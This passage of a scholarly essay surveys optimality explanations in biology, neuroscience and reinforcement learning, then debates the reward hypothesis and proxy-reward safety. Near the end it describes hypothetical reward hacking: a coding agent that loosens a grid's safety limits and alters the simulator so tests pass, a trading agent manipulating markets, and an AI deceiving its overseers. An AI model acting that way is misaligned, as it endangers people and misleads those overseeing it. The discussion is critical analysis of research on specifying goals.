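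So we cannot predict what a system will do from the bare statement that it maximises something. One of Ng and Russell's aims was to discover the reward that a natural system is optimising. To pick one from the many candidates, they had to add preferences of their own, such as a preference for rewards under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives. That may be sensible when teaching a robot by demonstration, but there is no reason to expect an animal's reward to have this property.

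To make a testable claim, an observer has to fix the objective, or at least a narrow family of objectives, before looking at the behaviour it is meant to explain. Suppose we claim that the foreman maximises discounted profit, with the original figures and a discount factor of 0.9. Then the foreman should stop repairing if the cost of a repair rises above 5.2, whereas a foreman who just dislikes worn machines will carry on. We can't predict the response from a reward defined to favour whatever the foreman does, because nobody can write that reward down until the foreman has responded to the new price.

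### Adaptation and its critics

Natural selection favours inherited traits that help their bearers survive and reproduce, so biologists have reason to think an animal may behave as if it were maximising something closely related to reproduction.

Geoff Parker's work on the yellow dung fly in the 1970s is a well-known example. The longer a male mates with one female, the more of her eggs he fertilises, but each extra minute adds less than the one before and delays his search for another female. Parker assumed that the male maximises the number of eggs he fertilises per minute over the long run, which is the average-reward criterion. He used measurements of fertilisation and search times to predict matings of about 41 minutes, and the observed average was about 36 minutes.

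In 1979 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin attacked this style of reasoning in "The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm". The dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on round arches, and setting a dome on such arches always leaves tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, where two arches meet. The mosaics fit these spaces so well that a visitor might suppose the architect put the spaces there to hold them. Gould and Lewontin thought that many traits of organisms are by-products of this kind, or results of chance or of the way embryos develop. They complained that biologists divided an organism into separate traits, invented a purpose for each, and tried another purpose if the first failed. If a trait looked poorly designed, they said, biologists called it the best compromise between competing demands.

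One of their cases was David Barash's study of mountain bluebirds. Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs, once before the females laid their eggs and twice afterwards. The males of the pairs attacked the stuffed bird less each time. Barash inferred that a male guards against rivals only while a rival could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the males might simply have learned that the stuffed bird was harmless. Barash could have checked this by showing some males the stuffed bird for the first time after the eggs were laid.

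Parker and John Maynard Smith replied to such criticism in "Optimality theory in evolutionary biology", published in *Nature* in 1990. They said that a biologist who builds an optimality model assumes that natural selection produces optimal animals, and isn't trying to prove it. The model tests a more specific hypothesis about which options an animal has, what it gains from each and what limits it. If the prediction fails, some part of that hypothesis is wrong. On this view, the biologist should respond to the missing five minutes in the dung fly's mating by looking for a cost or benefit that the model leaves out.

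This is a good defence of the method, but it makes the method much less useful for deciding whether organisms maximise one thing. If the biologist never gives up the assumption of optimality, no result can count for or against it. The defence also works only if the biologist tests the revised model on new observations. A biologist who keeps adding costs until the model gives 36 minutes is doing what Gould and Lewontin described.

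Theory also gives a reason for doubt, which Maynard Smith had done much to develop. When the best behaviour depends on what others do, selection need not increase organisms' average success. Suppose pairs of animals meet over food worth 2. Two peaceful animals share it and get 1 each, a fighter takes the whole 2 from a peaceful animal, and two fighters injure each other and average −1 each. In a peaceful population a fighter gets 2 rather than 1, so fighters spread. They stop spreading when they make up half the population, because both types then average 0.5. At that point no animal can do better by switching type, but selection has reduced the average from 1 to 0.5.

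### Nature's principle or the scientist's method

Physicists, economists and biologists all use optimality to explain things. In *The quest for optimality*, Schoemaker (1991) asked what their explanations have in common. He invited other researchers to say how far optimality is a principle of nature, a collection of loosely related scientific techniques, a standard for rational choice or a metaphysical way of looking at the world.

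Schoemaker discussed Fermat's principle that light takes the quickest path between two points. The principle correctly predicts how much a ray bends when it enters water, and it makes the ray sound as if it had a purpose. Wave theory predicts the same bending without assuming a purpose. Waves that travel by neighbouring paths reinforce each other where the travel time hardly changes from one path to the next, which happens around a maximum as well as a minimum. Light reflected from a strongly curved mirror can therefore take the slowest of the neighbouring paths. So light usually takes the quickest path but not always, and even when it does, that is not evidence that anything is trying to save time.

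His example from the social sciences was the economist's assumption of rationality. He warned that the idea of optimality is so flexible that researchers may look only for evidence that confirms it, rationalise behaviour after the event and mistake a good prediction for an explanation.

The economist Armen Alchian had shown in 1950 how easily the last mistake could happen. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer some distance away will meet only travellers on that road, and may admire their planning. Alchian argued that competition selects firms in a similar way. The survivors may look like profit-maximisers even if none of them calculated anything. They need only have done better than their actual rivals, so they may be far from the best possible.

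The published commentaries did not settle the matter. The psychologist Stephen Lea titled his "Why optimality is not worth arguing about". The economist Philippe Mongin wrote about an infinite regress, in which someone who takes account of the time and effort of deciding must first decide how much deciding to do, which also takes time and effort. Martin Daly titled his "Natural selection doesn't have goals, but it's the reason organisms do". That seems to me the natural position for a biologist, but it leaves open whether an organism's goals add up to a single objective.

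### What does a bacterium maximise?

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* offers a cleaner test than most animals do, because biologists know nearly all the chemical reactions in its central metabolism and can measure their rates, called fluxes, by feeding the cells glucose labelled with a heavy form of carbon. In a steady state, the cell uses each intermediate substance as fast as it makes it. The fluxes must therefore satisfy a set of linear equations, which has many solutions. In *flux balance analysis*, biologists pick one by assuming that the cell maximises some objective, usually growth.

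Schuetz, Kuepfer and Sauer (2007), in *Systematic evaluation of objective functions for predicting intracellular fluxes in Escherichia coli*, tested 11 objectives on a model with 98 reactions. They tried each objective alone and with eight sets of extra constraints, making 99 combinations, and compared the predictions with fluxes measured under six growth conditions. Ten ratios describing how the cell divides material at branch points were enough to determine all the fluxes.

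No single objective predicted the fluxes well in all six conditions. When glucose was plentiful and the cells had oxygen or nitrate, the best predictor was the yield of ATP (the molecule that carries energy in the cell) divided by the sum of the squared fluxes. A cell scores highly on this objective if it gets its energy with low reaction rates, and so with little enzyme. When nutrients were scarce, the same objective was almost useless without extra constraints, and the total yield of ATP or of new cell material predicted the fluxes best. Without oxygen or nitrate, all the main objectives did about equally well, but the cell then has so few options that this is weak evidence for any one objective.

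Acetate accounts for much of the difference. With plenty of glucose and oxygen, the cells turned 58 per cent of one central intermediate into acetate and released it. This wastes carbon, so a cell that always maximised its yield would not release so much. When glucose was scarce, the cells released almost none.

Schuetz and colleagues did not compare the objectives on quite equal terms, because they supplied the measured growth rate as an input when testing the ATP objectives but not when testing the growth objectives. They also found that extra constraints could make a poor objective fit the data, so an observer who may adjust the constraints has almost as much freedom as one who may adjust the objective. For example, maximum growth yield fitted the cells with plentiful glucose if the model limited their oxygen use tightly enough, but under one common assumption the limit had to be about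 half the lowest measured value.

Other researchers have worked backwards from the fluxes. *Optimization-based framework for inferring and testing hypothesized metabolic objective functions* describes a method for finding a weighted combination of fluxes whose maximisation would explain the data. However, many combinations may do so. The farmer's mixture of grain and soya, for example, is the cheapest adequate feed whenever a kilo of soya costs between half and three times as much as a kilo of grain, so the purchase reveals only that range. Zhao, Stettner and colleagues (2016), in *Mapping the landscape of metabolic goals of a cell*, therefore set out to map the possible objectives instead of choosing one.

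### Close to a Pareto surface

Several objectives together might succeed where a single one fails. In *Multidimensional Optimality of Microbial Metabolism*, Schuetz, Zamboni and colleagues (2012) compared 54 single objectives with 44 measured sets of fluxes from *E. coli*. Five of the objectives fitted under some conditions. They then calculated the surface formed by the Pareto-optimal outcomes for each pair and triple of these five.

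No pair of objectives accounted for all the measurements, but one set of three did, combining high ATP yield, high growth yield and a low total of fluxes. On axes running from 0 to 1, all 44 measurements lay within 0.025 of the Pareto surface, much closer than random sets of feasible fluxes. Measurements from eight other bacterial species also lay near the surface. Some mutants lay well below it, as expected if selection had brought the normal strains close to it.

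Adding objectives usually makes more outcomes Pareto-optimal, so a close fit is easier to get with three objectives than with one. The researchers also chose their three after seeing how well the candidates fitted. The comparison with random fluxes shows that a close fit is not automatic, but not that these three objectives are the ones that matter to the cell.

The measured fluxes lay just below the surface, where the cell has far more freedom than on it. The flux through one enzyme, for example, could be anywhere from 3 to 11 units with no further loss, yet different strains all had nearly the same flux. Schuetz, Zamboni and colleagues suggested that the cells stay at a point from which they can adjust to other conditions with little change in flux. They calculated that the measured fluxes did need smaller adjustments than fluxes on the surface.

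Gould and Lewontin might have recognised this as a new purpose brought in to explain a shortfall, but the researchers had a separate test. A population of *E. coli* had evolved for 1,000 generations on alternating glucose and acetate, and had split into two types. One switched quickly from glucose to acetate, and the other grew fast on glucose but switched slowly. As predicted, the quick switchers needed smaller adjustments than their ancestor. The slow switchers, which the hypothesis did not cover, needed larger ones. The experiment supports the idea that easy adjustment can be an advantage, but one of the two types evolved to adjust less easily.

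The bacterium's three goals are compatible with a single one, because maximising growth rate alone might produce the whole pattern. If making the enzymes needed for growth takes up much of a cell's resources, the fastest-growing cell will use glucose sparingly when glucose is scarce, and enzymes sparingly when glucose is plentiful. More generally, every Pareto-optimal outcome maximises some score that rises with each objective. The measurements do rule out one simple formula, such as maximum growth yield, that holds in every condition.

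### Triangles of finches and ammonites

Also in 2012, Uri Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel applied the same idea to the shapes of animals. Suppose an animal has to perform two tasks, each with one best body shape (an *archetype*), and does worse at a task the further its shape is from that task's archetype. If every shape is plotted as a point, then for any point off the straight line between the two archetypes, the nearest point on the line is closer to both. An animal with the shape at that nearest point would do better at both tasks, so selection should leave only shapes on the line. With three tasks, the shapes should fill a triangle, even if biologists measure dozens of traits.

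Alon's group found such patterns in older data. The relative sizes of the molars in 29 rodent species lie roughly along a line, with plant-eaters at one end, meat-eaters at the other and species with mixed diets in between. Five measurements of Darwin's ground finches vary almost entirely along two dimensions, and the birds fill a triangle when plotted on them. The species near its three corners specialise in large hard seeds, in small soft seeds, and in insects and nectar.

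The statistical test behind these findings shuffled each trait among the species and measured how often the shuffled data fitted a triangle as well as the real data did. Edelaar (2013), in *Comment on "Evolutionary trade-offs, Pareto optimality, and the geometry of phenotype space"*, objected that this treats species as independent. Two finches may have similar beaks because they inherited them from a recent common ancestor, in which case they are closer to one observation than two. Alon's group reported further tests in *Response to comment on "Evolutionary trade-offs, Pareto optimality, and the geometry of phenotype space"* (2013) and maintained that the data still supported the theory.

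Sun and Zhang (2021), in *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference*, tested the group's software, ParTI, on data that contained no adaptation. They simulated 100 traits that changed at random along a family tree of 100 species, and did this for 100 different trees. ParTI found a significant Pareto front in 75 of the 100 cases. When all the species were equally related to one another, it found none. Sun and Zhang also objected that users have to make many arbitrary choices, which gives them many chances to find a significant result.

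Their test on real data was more debatable. They used gene activity in 1,484 yeast strains, each missing one gene and given no time to adapt to the loss. ParTI found a triangle in these data, but it also found one in repeated measurements of normal yeast.

Adler, Tendler and colleagues (2021) replied for Alon's group in *Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis in Pareto Task Inference*. They suggested that the repeated batches of yeast had grown in slightly different conditions and responded adaptively. This is possible, but one could explain almost any triangle this way. Their stronger point was that ParTI found no triangle in the 703 strains whose gene activity really differed from normal.

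Adler and colleagues also introduced a test that swaps traits only between the closest relatives, which preserves most of the family resemblance. Triangles for ammonite shells and for mammal life histories passed, with p-values of 0.012 and 0.024. The ammonites provide separate evidence, because mass extinctions twice reduced them to a handful of genera, and both times their descendants spread out to fill the same triangle. A shared ancestor can hardly explain why the corners came back in the same places, but a limit on how shells can grow might.

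So the evidence for trade-offs is fairly good for the ammonites and weaker where nobody has allowed for ancestry. *ParTIpy*, a newer software package, uses the same method to infer the tasks of individual cells, and assumes that evolution drives organisms towards Pareto-optimality. Because of that assumption, its results can help identify which tasks an organism might be trading off, but they are not evidence that the organism is optimal.

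### A common currency in the brain

An animal that chooses between food, water and safety has to compare them, and it could do so on a single scale of value. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey is indifferent between one drop of the first juice and three of the second, a drop of the first is worth three times as much to it. Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of the chosen juice on this scale, whichever juice it was and whichever side it was offered on. Human brain imaging gives similar evidence. In 2013 Oscar Bartra, Joseph McGuire and Joseph Kable combined 206 studies and found two regions where activity rose with the value of many kinds of reward.

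Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv disputed the usual interpretation of such results in a 2021 article, "The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)". Economists infer values from choices, but a person's choices can fit a scale of value even if the brain contains no such scale. Brain activity that rises with an option's value doesn't prove that the brain represents value either, because a more valuable option also attracts more attention and makes the animal more likely to act. Hayden and Niv proposed that brains often learn directly what to do, without first working out what each option is worth.

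Suppose an animal repeatedly chooses between A, which gives a reward of 3, and B, which gives a reward of 2. It could learn both values and compare them. Or it could repeat whatever turned out better than usual, and form a habit of choosing A without learning the value of either option. The two methods lead to the same choices until the animal meets a new combination of options.

In experiments of this kind, people have made choices that a common scale of value should rule out. In 2018 Sophie Bavard, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues had people learn about options in fixed pairs and then choose between options from different pairs. People tended to overrate the better option from a poor pair relative to the worse option from a rich pair, even when the option from the poor pair paid less. This counts against a fixed scale, but people may still store values relative to the alternatives they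 had at the time.

The other side also has causal evidence. In 2020 Padoa-Schioppa's group applied electric currents to the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys. Weak currents shifted the monkeys' choices as if an offer had become more valuable, and strong ones made the choices more erratic. The region therefore contributes to these choices. But a current that strengthened a learned tendency to pick an offer might have much the same effect as one that raised the offer's value.

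Even Hayden and Niv's alternative needs some signal of whether an outcome was better than usual, and many neuroscientists think that dopamine neurons provide it. These neurons fire more when a reward exceeds what the animal expected. In 2025 Paul Masset and colleagues reported in *Nature* that dopamine neurons in mice discount the future at different rates. A neuron that discounted steeply in one task tended to do so in another, so the rate seems to be a property of the individual neuron.

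How the brain combines these signals affects whether an animal can act on a single discounted sum. Suppose half the neurons discount by a factor of 0.9 per step and half by 0.5, and behaviour follows the plain average. The weights on the next three steps are then 0.7, 0.53 and about 0.43. Each neuron discounts at a constant rate, but the average falls by 30 per cent over the first step and by only about 19 per cent over the third. An animal with these weights would sometimes abandon its plans, as Strotz's consumer did.

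## The reward hypothesis and the dispute over scalar reward, 2004 to 2026

Bellman's and Howard's methods need the rewards and transition probabilities in advance. In reinforcement learning, a program starts without them and learns by acting and receiving rewards. Researchers in this field adopted the MDP's objective, an expected sum of rewards, and some came to think it could express any goal.

### From a modelling choice to a thesis

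Suppose the owner of the two-state machine does not know what a repair costs or whether it works. The owner can start with guesses about the values and correct them after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

R is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. The expression in brackets is the *reward prediction error*, the difference between how good things now look and how good the owner expected them to be. If the owner's guesses are 20 for a worn machine and 28 for a good one, and a repair costing 4 works, the error is −4 + 0.9 × 28 − 20 = 1.2. With α = 0.5, the owner raises the guess for a worn machine to 20.6. If the owner keeps repairing and gradually reduces α, the guesses approach the true values for that policy.

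Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, came to the field from the psychology of animal learning. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview by Stephen Hanson, he says he was amazed that AI had no place for learning by reward and penalty. He adds that operations researchers did maximise reward, but computed the best policy instead of learning it.

An inventory manager who chooses a penalty for one warehouse can choose a different kind of objective for the next problem, but a learning algorithm meant to work on any task needs all its goals in the same form. Rewards provide such a form. A programmer can use one algorithm both to win at backgammon, with a reward of 1 for a win, and to leave a maze, with a reward of −1 for every step inside, changing only the rewards. Examples like these make it easy to assume that every goal can be expressed this way.

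According to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Sutton stated the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as the maximisation of "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The signal is the reward, and "received" means that it comes from outside the part of the system that makes decisions.

People have used the hypothesis to support three different claims:

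- *Expression*: for every goal, there is a reward whose maximisation amounts to pursuing that goal.
- *Intelligence*: maximising a reward is enough to produce intelligent behaviour.
- *Design*: people who build learning systems should give each one a single reward.

Sutton's sentence states only the claim about expression, and the other two claims do not follow from it. A reward for collecting pebbles might produce great intelligence serving a goal that nobody wants. Even if a perfect reward for running a hospital exists, the hospital's managers may be unable to find it, and might then do better with several separate measures.

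Whether people maximise reward is a separate question, which Sutton discussed with the philosopher Julia Haas in 2023. They distinguished reward from pleasure. As Taha reports, an athlete who trains through pain can still be pursuing reward, and someone who picks up litter may be rewarded with other people's approval. But some people pick up litter on empty beaches, and we would need evidence besides the litter-picking to credit them with an inner reward for it.

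### "Reward is enough"

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton argued for the claim about intelligence in their 2021 paper "Reward is enough". McGill University's *Reward is Enough*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, gives most of the argument, which we can put in five steps:

1. Intelligence is a collection of abilities, such as perception, memory, planning and language.
2. Rewards can represent a wide variety of goals.
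3. In a rich enough environment, an agent needs many of these abilities to collect much of even a simple reward.
4. An agent that is good enough at maximising such a reward must therefore have them.
5. We can therefore understand the abilities of intelligence as serving the maximisation of reward.

Silver and colleagues also drew a practical conclusion, that maximising reward is a promising way to build artificial general intelligence.

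Their main example for the third step is a squirrel that minimises hunger. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. They argued that a single goal also explains why an ability exists. An animal learns to tell crocodiles from logs so that it doesn't get eaten, and a researcher who studies recognition as a separate task can miss that reason.

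The evidence from machines was the Go program AlphaGo. Earlier programmers had treated the shapes of stones, local tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaGo maximised the number of games it won, and became good at all three. This is a success for one reward, but the rules of Go leave few ways to win except by playing well, and a richer environment may offer shortcuts. Silver and colleagues suggested that a robot rewarded for a clean kitchen would need language, to predict future mess from conversation, and social skill, to encourage children to make less of it. But the robot could also keep the kitchen clean without these abilities, by locking the door. The third step therefore has to be checked for each reward and environment.

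The fourth step applies only to an agent that is already good at maximising reward, and does not explain how an agent becomes good at it. When Hanson asked why the paper did not explain how an agent builds a model of the world, Sutton replied that reward was enough "for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution". He also told AIhub that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". If so, experiments cannot test that part of the thesis, though they can test whether an agent trained with a particular learning method and reward develops abilities that nobody trained separately.

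Herbert Roitblat made a similar complaint in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021). He called the thesis so vague that it was almost meaningless, and said that Silver and colleagues kept repeating that observed solutions were consistent with it instead of offering specific evidence. The problem arises with language models, which developers first train to predict text and then train further with rewards. A critic can attribute much of their ability to prediction, but a defender can count every correct prediction as a reward. If that is allowed, it is hard to think of a successful training method that would count against the thesis.

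### Does a final choice settle the matter?

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) accepted that agents might maximise reward but denied that the reward could always be a single number. They gave computational, biological and safety arguments for vector rewards.

The obvious answer to all these objections is that an agent with many objectives still has to do one thing, so some scalar ranking fits every final choice. This is true, but we can write down the ranking only after the agent has chosen, as with a reward defined to favour whatever the foreman does. A ranking of complete policies also isn't a reward, because a reward has to assign numbers to single steps.

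### The computational argument

Silver and colleagues wrote that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues replied that some good compromises are not optimal for any weights, such as the fishery policy that gave each group 4 points. A scalar reward can still handle this case fairly well if, at the end of each run, the agency gives a reward equal to the product of the two groups' totals.

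They also said that no scalar can represent a lexicographic ordering. That is correct if both goals can take any value on a continuous scale, but it is not correct in a finite MDP, as noted earlier.

Their argument about changing goals is harder to answer. Suppose a self-driving car can take a fast route (30 minutes, 4 litres of fuel) or a slow one (40 minutes, 2 litres). If a litre counts as much as 3 minutes, the routes total 42 and 46, so the car takes the fast one. If fuel becomes twice as expensive, the totals become 54 and 52, and the slow route is better. A program that has learned only the original totals has to learn again from new rewards, while one that has learned minutes and litres separately can switch at once.

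The car minimises one number at either price, so the obvious answer is right about how the car chooses but doesn't address how it learns. A better reply is that engineers can include the price of fuel in the state and train the car at many prices. The car can then adapt to a change in price with a scalar reward. But the engineers must anticipate which prices will change, much as engineers who use a vector must decide which quantities to record.

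The two sides also disagree about which approach is more general. Silver and colleagues treated problems with several objectives as special cases, whereas Vamplew and colleagues correctly point out that a scalar is a vector with one component. But choosing the car's route with vectors also requires a rule for comparing them, and if that rule is a utility function, it turns each vector into a scalar.

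They agree that a scalar reward is enough for some abilities, including imitation and acquiring knowledge, but think social behaviour is different, and cite a result from game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Finite games with scalar payoffs always have one if players may randomise, but games with vector payoffs may not. However, this difference depends on how players evaluate their payoffs, not on the number of objectives. If each player applies a utility function to every outcome and then averages the resulting utilities, the payoffs are scalar and an equilibrium is guaranteed. The guarantee can fail when players average the vectors first and then apply a non-linear utility function.

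### The biological argument

If vector rewards are useful, animals should show signs of them. Vamplew and colleagues found multiple objectives at five levels, from brain chemistry to human values. Even the appetite for salt depends on signals from taste receptors, from swallowing and digestion, and from detectors of the blood's concentration. Dopamine neurons may all signal reward prediction errors, but the signals drive learning in many domains. If some brain region does represent value on a common scale, the relative values of rewards still change, because food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one.

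A single reward function can represent goods whose relative value changes. Suppose the reward for eating equals an animal's hunger and the reward for drinking equals its thirst, both on a scale from 0 to 10. An animal with a hunger of 8 and a thirst of 3 will eat, and one with a hunger of 2 and a thirst of 6 will drink. The relative value of food and water differs between the two cases, but the formula is the same because hunger and thirst are part of the state.

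They also argue that pain and hunger cannot share one signal, because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait hours or days. But value functions are meant to compare present and future harms. A more serious difficulty would arise if the two drives discounted the future at different rates.

The biological evidence is much stronger as a description of how the brain works. Predicting what an animal will learn requires knowing which signals train which parts of its brain, and a scalar ranking that fits the animal's choices does not provide that information.

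Silver and colleagues could also appeal to evolution in reply. Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution optimises only for reproductive fitness, and say that it has produced animals with many internal rewards. (They concede more than they need to, since selection can lower average success, as in the example of animals that fight over food.) A machine with one external reward might likewise construct useful internal ones. For instance, a team of rovers rewarded only for discovering life on another planet could learn faster with smaller rewards for promising steps along the way. Vamplew and colleagues think it would be more practical for engineers to supply several rewards directly, but they admit that practicality is not an argument against the hypothesis.

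### The safety argument

To argue that a simple reward could lead to general intelligence, Silver and colleagues imagined an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent tools and found a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues found this alarmingly similar to Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that enslaves humanity to make paperclips. In a less dramatic example, programs that trade energy for households might learn to manipulate the market if this cut the bills.

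They would remedy this by giving a system separate objectives for safety and ethics and letting people review how it trades them off. In their *review-and-adjust cycle*, the system finds good policies for many possible utility functions, an overseer selects one, and people inspect the results and change the selection or the objectives.

Adding objectives alone does not make a maximiser safe. If the pebble collector's utility function covers pebbles, human safety and clean beaches, it still combines them into one number, and the collector may still ruin anything the function leaves out. The cycle can help because people see the separate amounts and can change course. The obvious answer about scalar rankings does not affect this benefit, because a final ranking does not show why one option ranked first. Engineers with a scalar reward can get part of the benefit by recording each of its terms,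 but they would also need estimates of the results of other policies to see the alternatives.

Vamplew and colleagues also want a system to stop or ask for help when it meets an unfamiliar trade-off, as when a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. A program that tracks its uncertainty about a single reward could do that too. They acknowledge that a superintelligent system might deceive its overseers, so their approach comes with no guarantee.

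Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, extended the ethical case against a single reward. Different moral theories usually have no common scale, they argue, and a combined reward depends on how the designer scales each part. They would like machines to have lasting dispositions, such as honesty, that survive changes in incentives. One method they discuss starts from a model policy, say one that is honest 90 per cent of the time, and maximises

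E[return] − λL

where L is the mean squared difference between the program's action probabilities and the model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose lying earns 10 and honesty earns 8 in a single decision. A program that maximises only reward always lies. If p is the program's probability of being honest, the formula becomes 10 − 2p − λ(p − 0.9)², which is highest at p = 0.9 − 1/λ. A program that maximises this formula is therefore honest 40 per cent of the time when λ = 2 and 80 per cent when λ = 10.

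Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether any such method can avoid reducing ethics to a scalar reward in the end. This method reduces it to a single number, but that number is not an expected sum of rewards. If lying and honesty had fixed rewards, the program would always lie, always be honest, or be indifferent between them. It would never strictly prefer an 80 per cent chance of honesty. The method therefore still has a single objective, but it is an exception to the reward hypothesis unless the designer can rewrite it with different states or actions.

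### "Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning"

Some researchers within the field have also become more cautious about the hypothesis. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise researchers for concentrating on modelling environments and neglecting agents, for treating learning as a search that can stop once a solution is found, and for assuming that rewards can express all goals. They would abandon the first two assumptions entirely but keep the third, the reward hypothesis, in a more qualified form.

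A 2023 theorem established that a standard reward can represent a set of preferences only if they satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth condition about time. Anyone who specifies such a reward therefore assumes that all five conditions hold, perhaps without realizing it.

They worry most about completeness, because it requires people to compare a walk on the beach with a breakfast, or happiness with justice. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length. Someone with a free morning will either walk or eat, but, like the engineer with two controllers, may pick one without judging it at least as good as the other.

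Abel and colleagues also say that the independence axiom rules out risk-sensitive objectives, which is too broad. The axiom excludes the Allais choices, but a person who values money by its square root is averse to risk and satisfies all four axioms.

They recommend that researchers learn what the axioms exclude and consider other ways of stating goals, including preferences, constraints, measures of risk, average reward, logical formulas and open-ended goals. They do not offer any one of these as the replacement for the reward hypothesis. Several of the alternatives still give each policy one number, so the proposal is mainly an argument against relying on expected cumulative reward alone.

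Abel and colleagues propose treating learning as continual adaptation rather than as a process that ends with a solution. This makes evaluation harder, because a program that never settles on a policy has no final policy to compare with the best one. They leave open how researchers should measure such a program's progress.

### A good reward, written down wrongly

Even if some reward captures exactly what a designer wants, the designer may write down a different one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much information a designer would have to supply to make a very capable agent safe.

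In their model, a true reward r* gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. An outcome can be a whole history of events. The agent receives a *proxy reward* r̂ instead, learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected r̂. Both rewards are *consequentialist*, meaning they depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

Marklund and colleagues call an agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold t, set somewhere between the results of two agents that don't know the true reward. The first also knows nothing about the environment and acts more or less at random, so it usually does little harm. An untrained robot, for example, just falls over. The second knows the environment thoroughly but maximises an arbitrary reward, and may rearrange the world into something worthless.

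Their main theorem makes three important assumptions:

- The true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent and have the same distribution, so that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about another.
- Which outcomes the agent can bring about is unrelated to how good they are.
- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment.

Under these assumptions, if the agent performs at or above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

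(1/a) × [ t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)) ]

bits of information about the true reward. Here b is the average true reward from maximising the best arbitrary reward, plus half its standard deviation. The number a measures attainability. For each outcome, we take the highest probability with which a well-informed agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments, and a is the largest of these figures.

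A simplified version of the model explains the factor 1/a. Every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the agent can attain only a fraction a of them, but the designer does not know which ones it can attain. The agent goes down the proxy's ranking until it finds an attainable outcome, which takes about 1/a entries on average. The designer therefore has to get a long list of outcomes right instead of one.

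In this version, b is the proportion of outcomes that are safe. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the agent must end safely at least half the time, the expression in square brackets is about 4 bits. The designer must then supply at least 4,000 bits if attainability is one in 1,000, and at least 4 billion bits, or about half a gigabyte, if it is one in a billion.

Half a gigabyte is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues reach far larger totals by supposing that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem depends on the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be much less than a full description of one. If half of all outcomes were safe, one bit would be enough. Picking one out would take a terabyte only if safe outcomes were as rare as one in 2 to the power of 8 trillion. They may be that rare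 among all physically possible arrangements of the world, but Marklund and colleagues do not estimate this.

The assumption of independence is also unrealistic, because people value similar outcomes similarly. A second theorem therefore groups outcomes into cells whose members all have the same reward. The formula is the same, except that *a* now measures how easily the agent can reach a cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may hardly change the result, because the agent might be able to reach either all the outcomes in a cell or none of them. That seems doubtful for large cells. For example, one cell might contain all histories in which an electricity grid keeps running within its safety limits. A capable agent could nearly always reach at least one of those histories, so *a* would be close to 1 and the long list would no longer be necessary.

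The paper's example of an electricity grid nevertheless shows how a plausible proxy can fail. A utility rewards a coding agent for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator to keep the software passing. Both changes raise the proxy reward and make a serious blackout more likely. An engineer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but would still have to anticipate others.

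A third theorem shows that a poor proxy can be useful if the agent does not pursue it too hard. The agent chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximise

λ E[r̂] − D(P‖P₀)

where P₀ spreads its probability evenly over the best uninformed policies and D measures how far P departs from it. For any limit on the designer's information above zero, there is some proxy and some positive λ that give a better result than acting without information, provided that some of the policies in P₀ are in fact better than others. The theorem does not say how to find them, or how large the improvement is.

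Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective produced by modern industrial methods of AI development, but not every system built with these methods necessarily meets the theorem's conditions. Developers often stop training early and deploy a system without further learning, and Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a system behaves as if it were maximising its training reward. The results also do not cover a system that imitates human actions, because its objective concerns the actions themselves.

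The theorem still applies to vector rewards if a fixed utility function turns them into one number for each outcome. In that case, adding objectives helps only if they provide more information about what the designer wants. The theorem does not apply to the review-and-adjust cycle that Vamplew and colleagues proposed, because people can change the objective after seeing what the system does. Marklund and colleagues also recommend research on objectives that people keep updating. For example, an agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, so the designer would not have to describe every safe outcome in advance. But someone would have to notice before the blackout that the grid's safety limits had changed.

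## What a reward function can and cannot express, 2021 to 2026

Marklund and colleagues assumed that some reward captures what the designer wants, and asked how much information is needed to specify it. Other papers, from 2021 onwards, examined whether such a reward exists. The answer depends on what counts as a task and on how much of the past the reward may be based on.

### Keeping to one side

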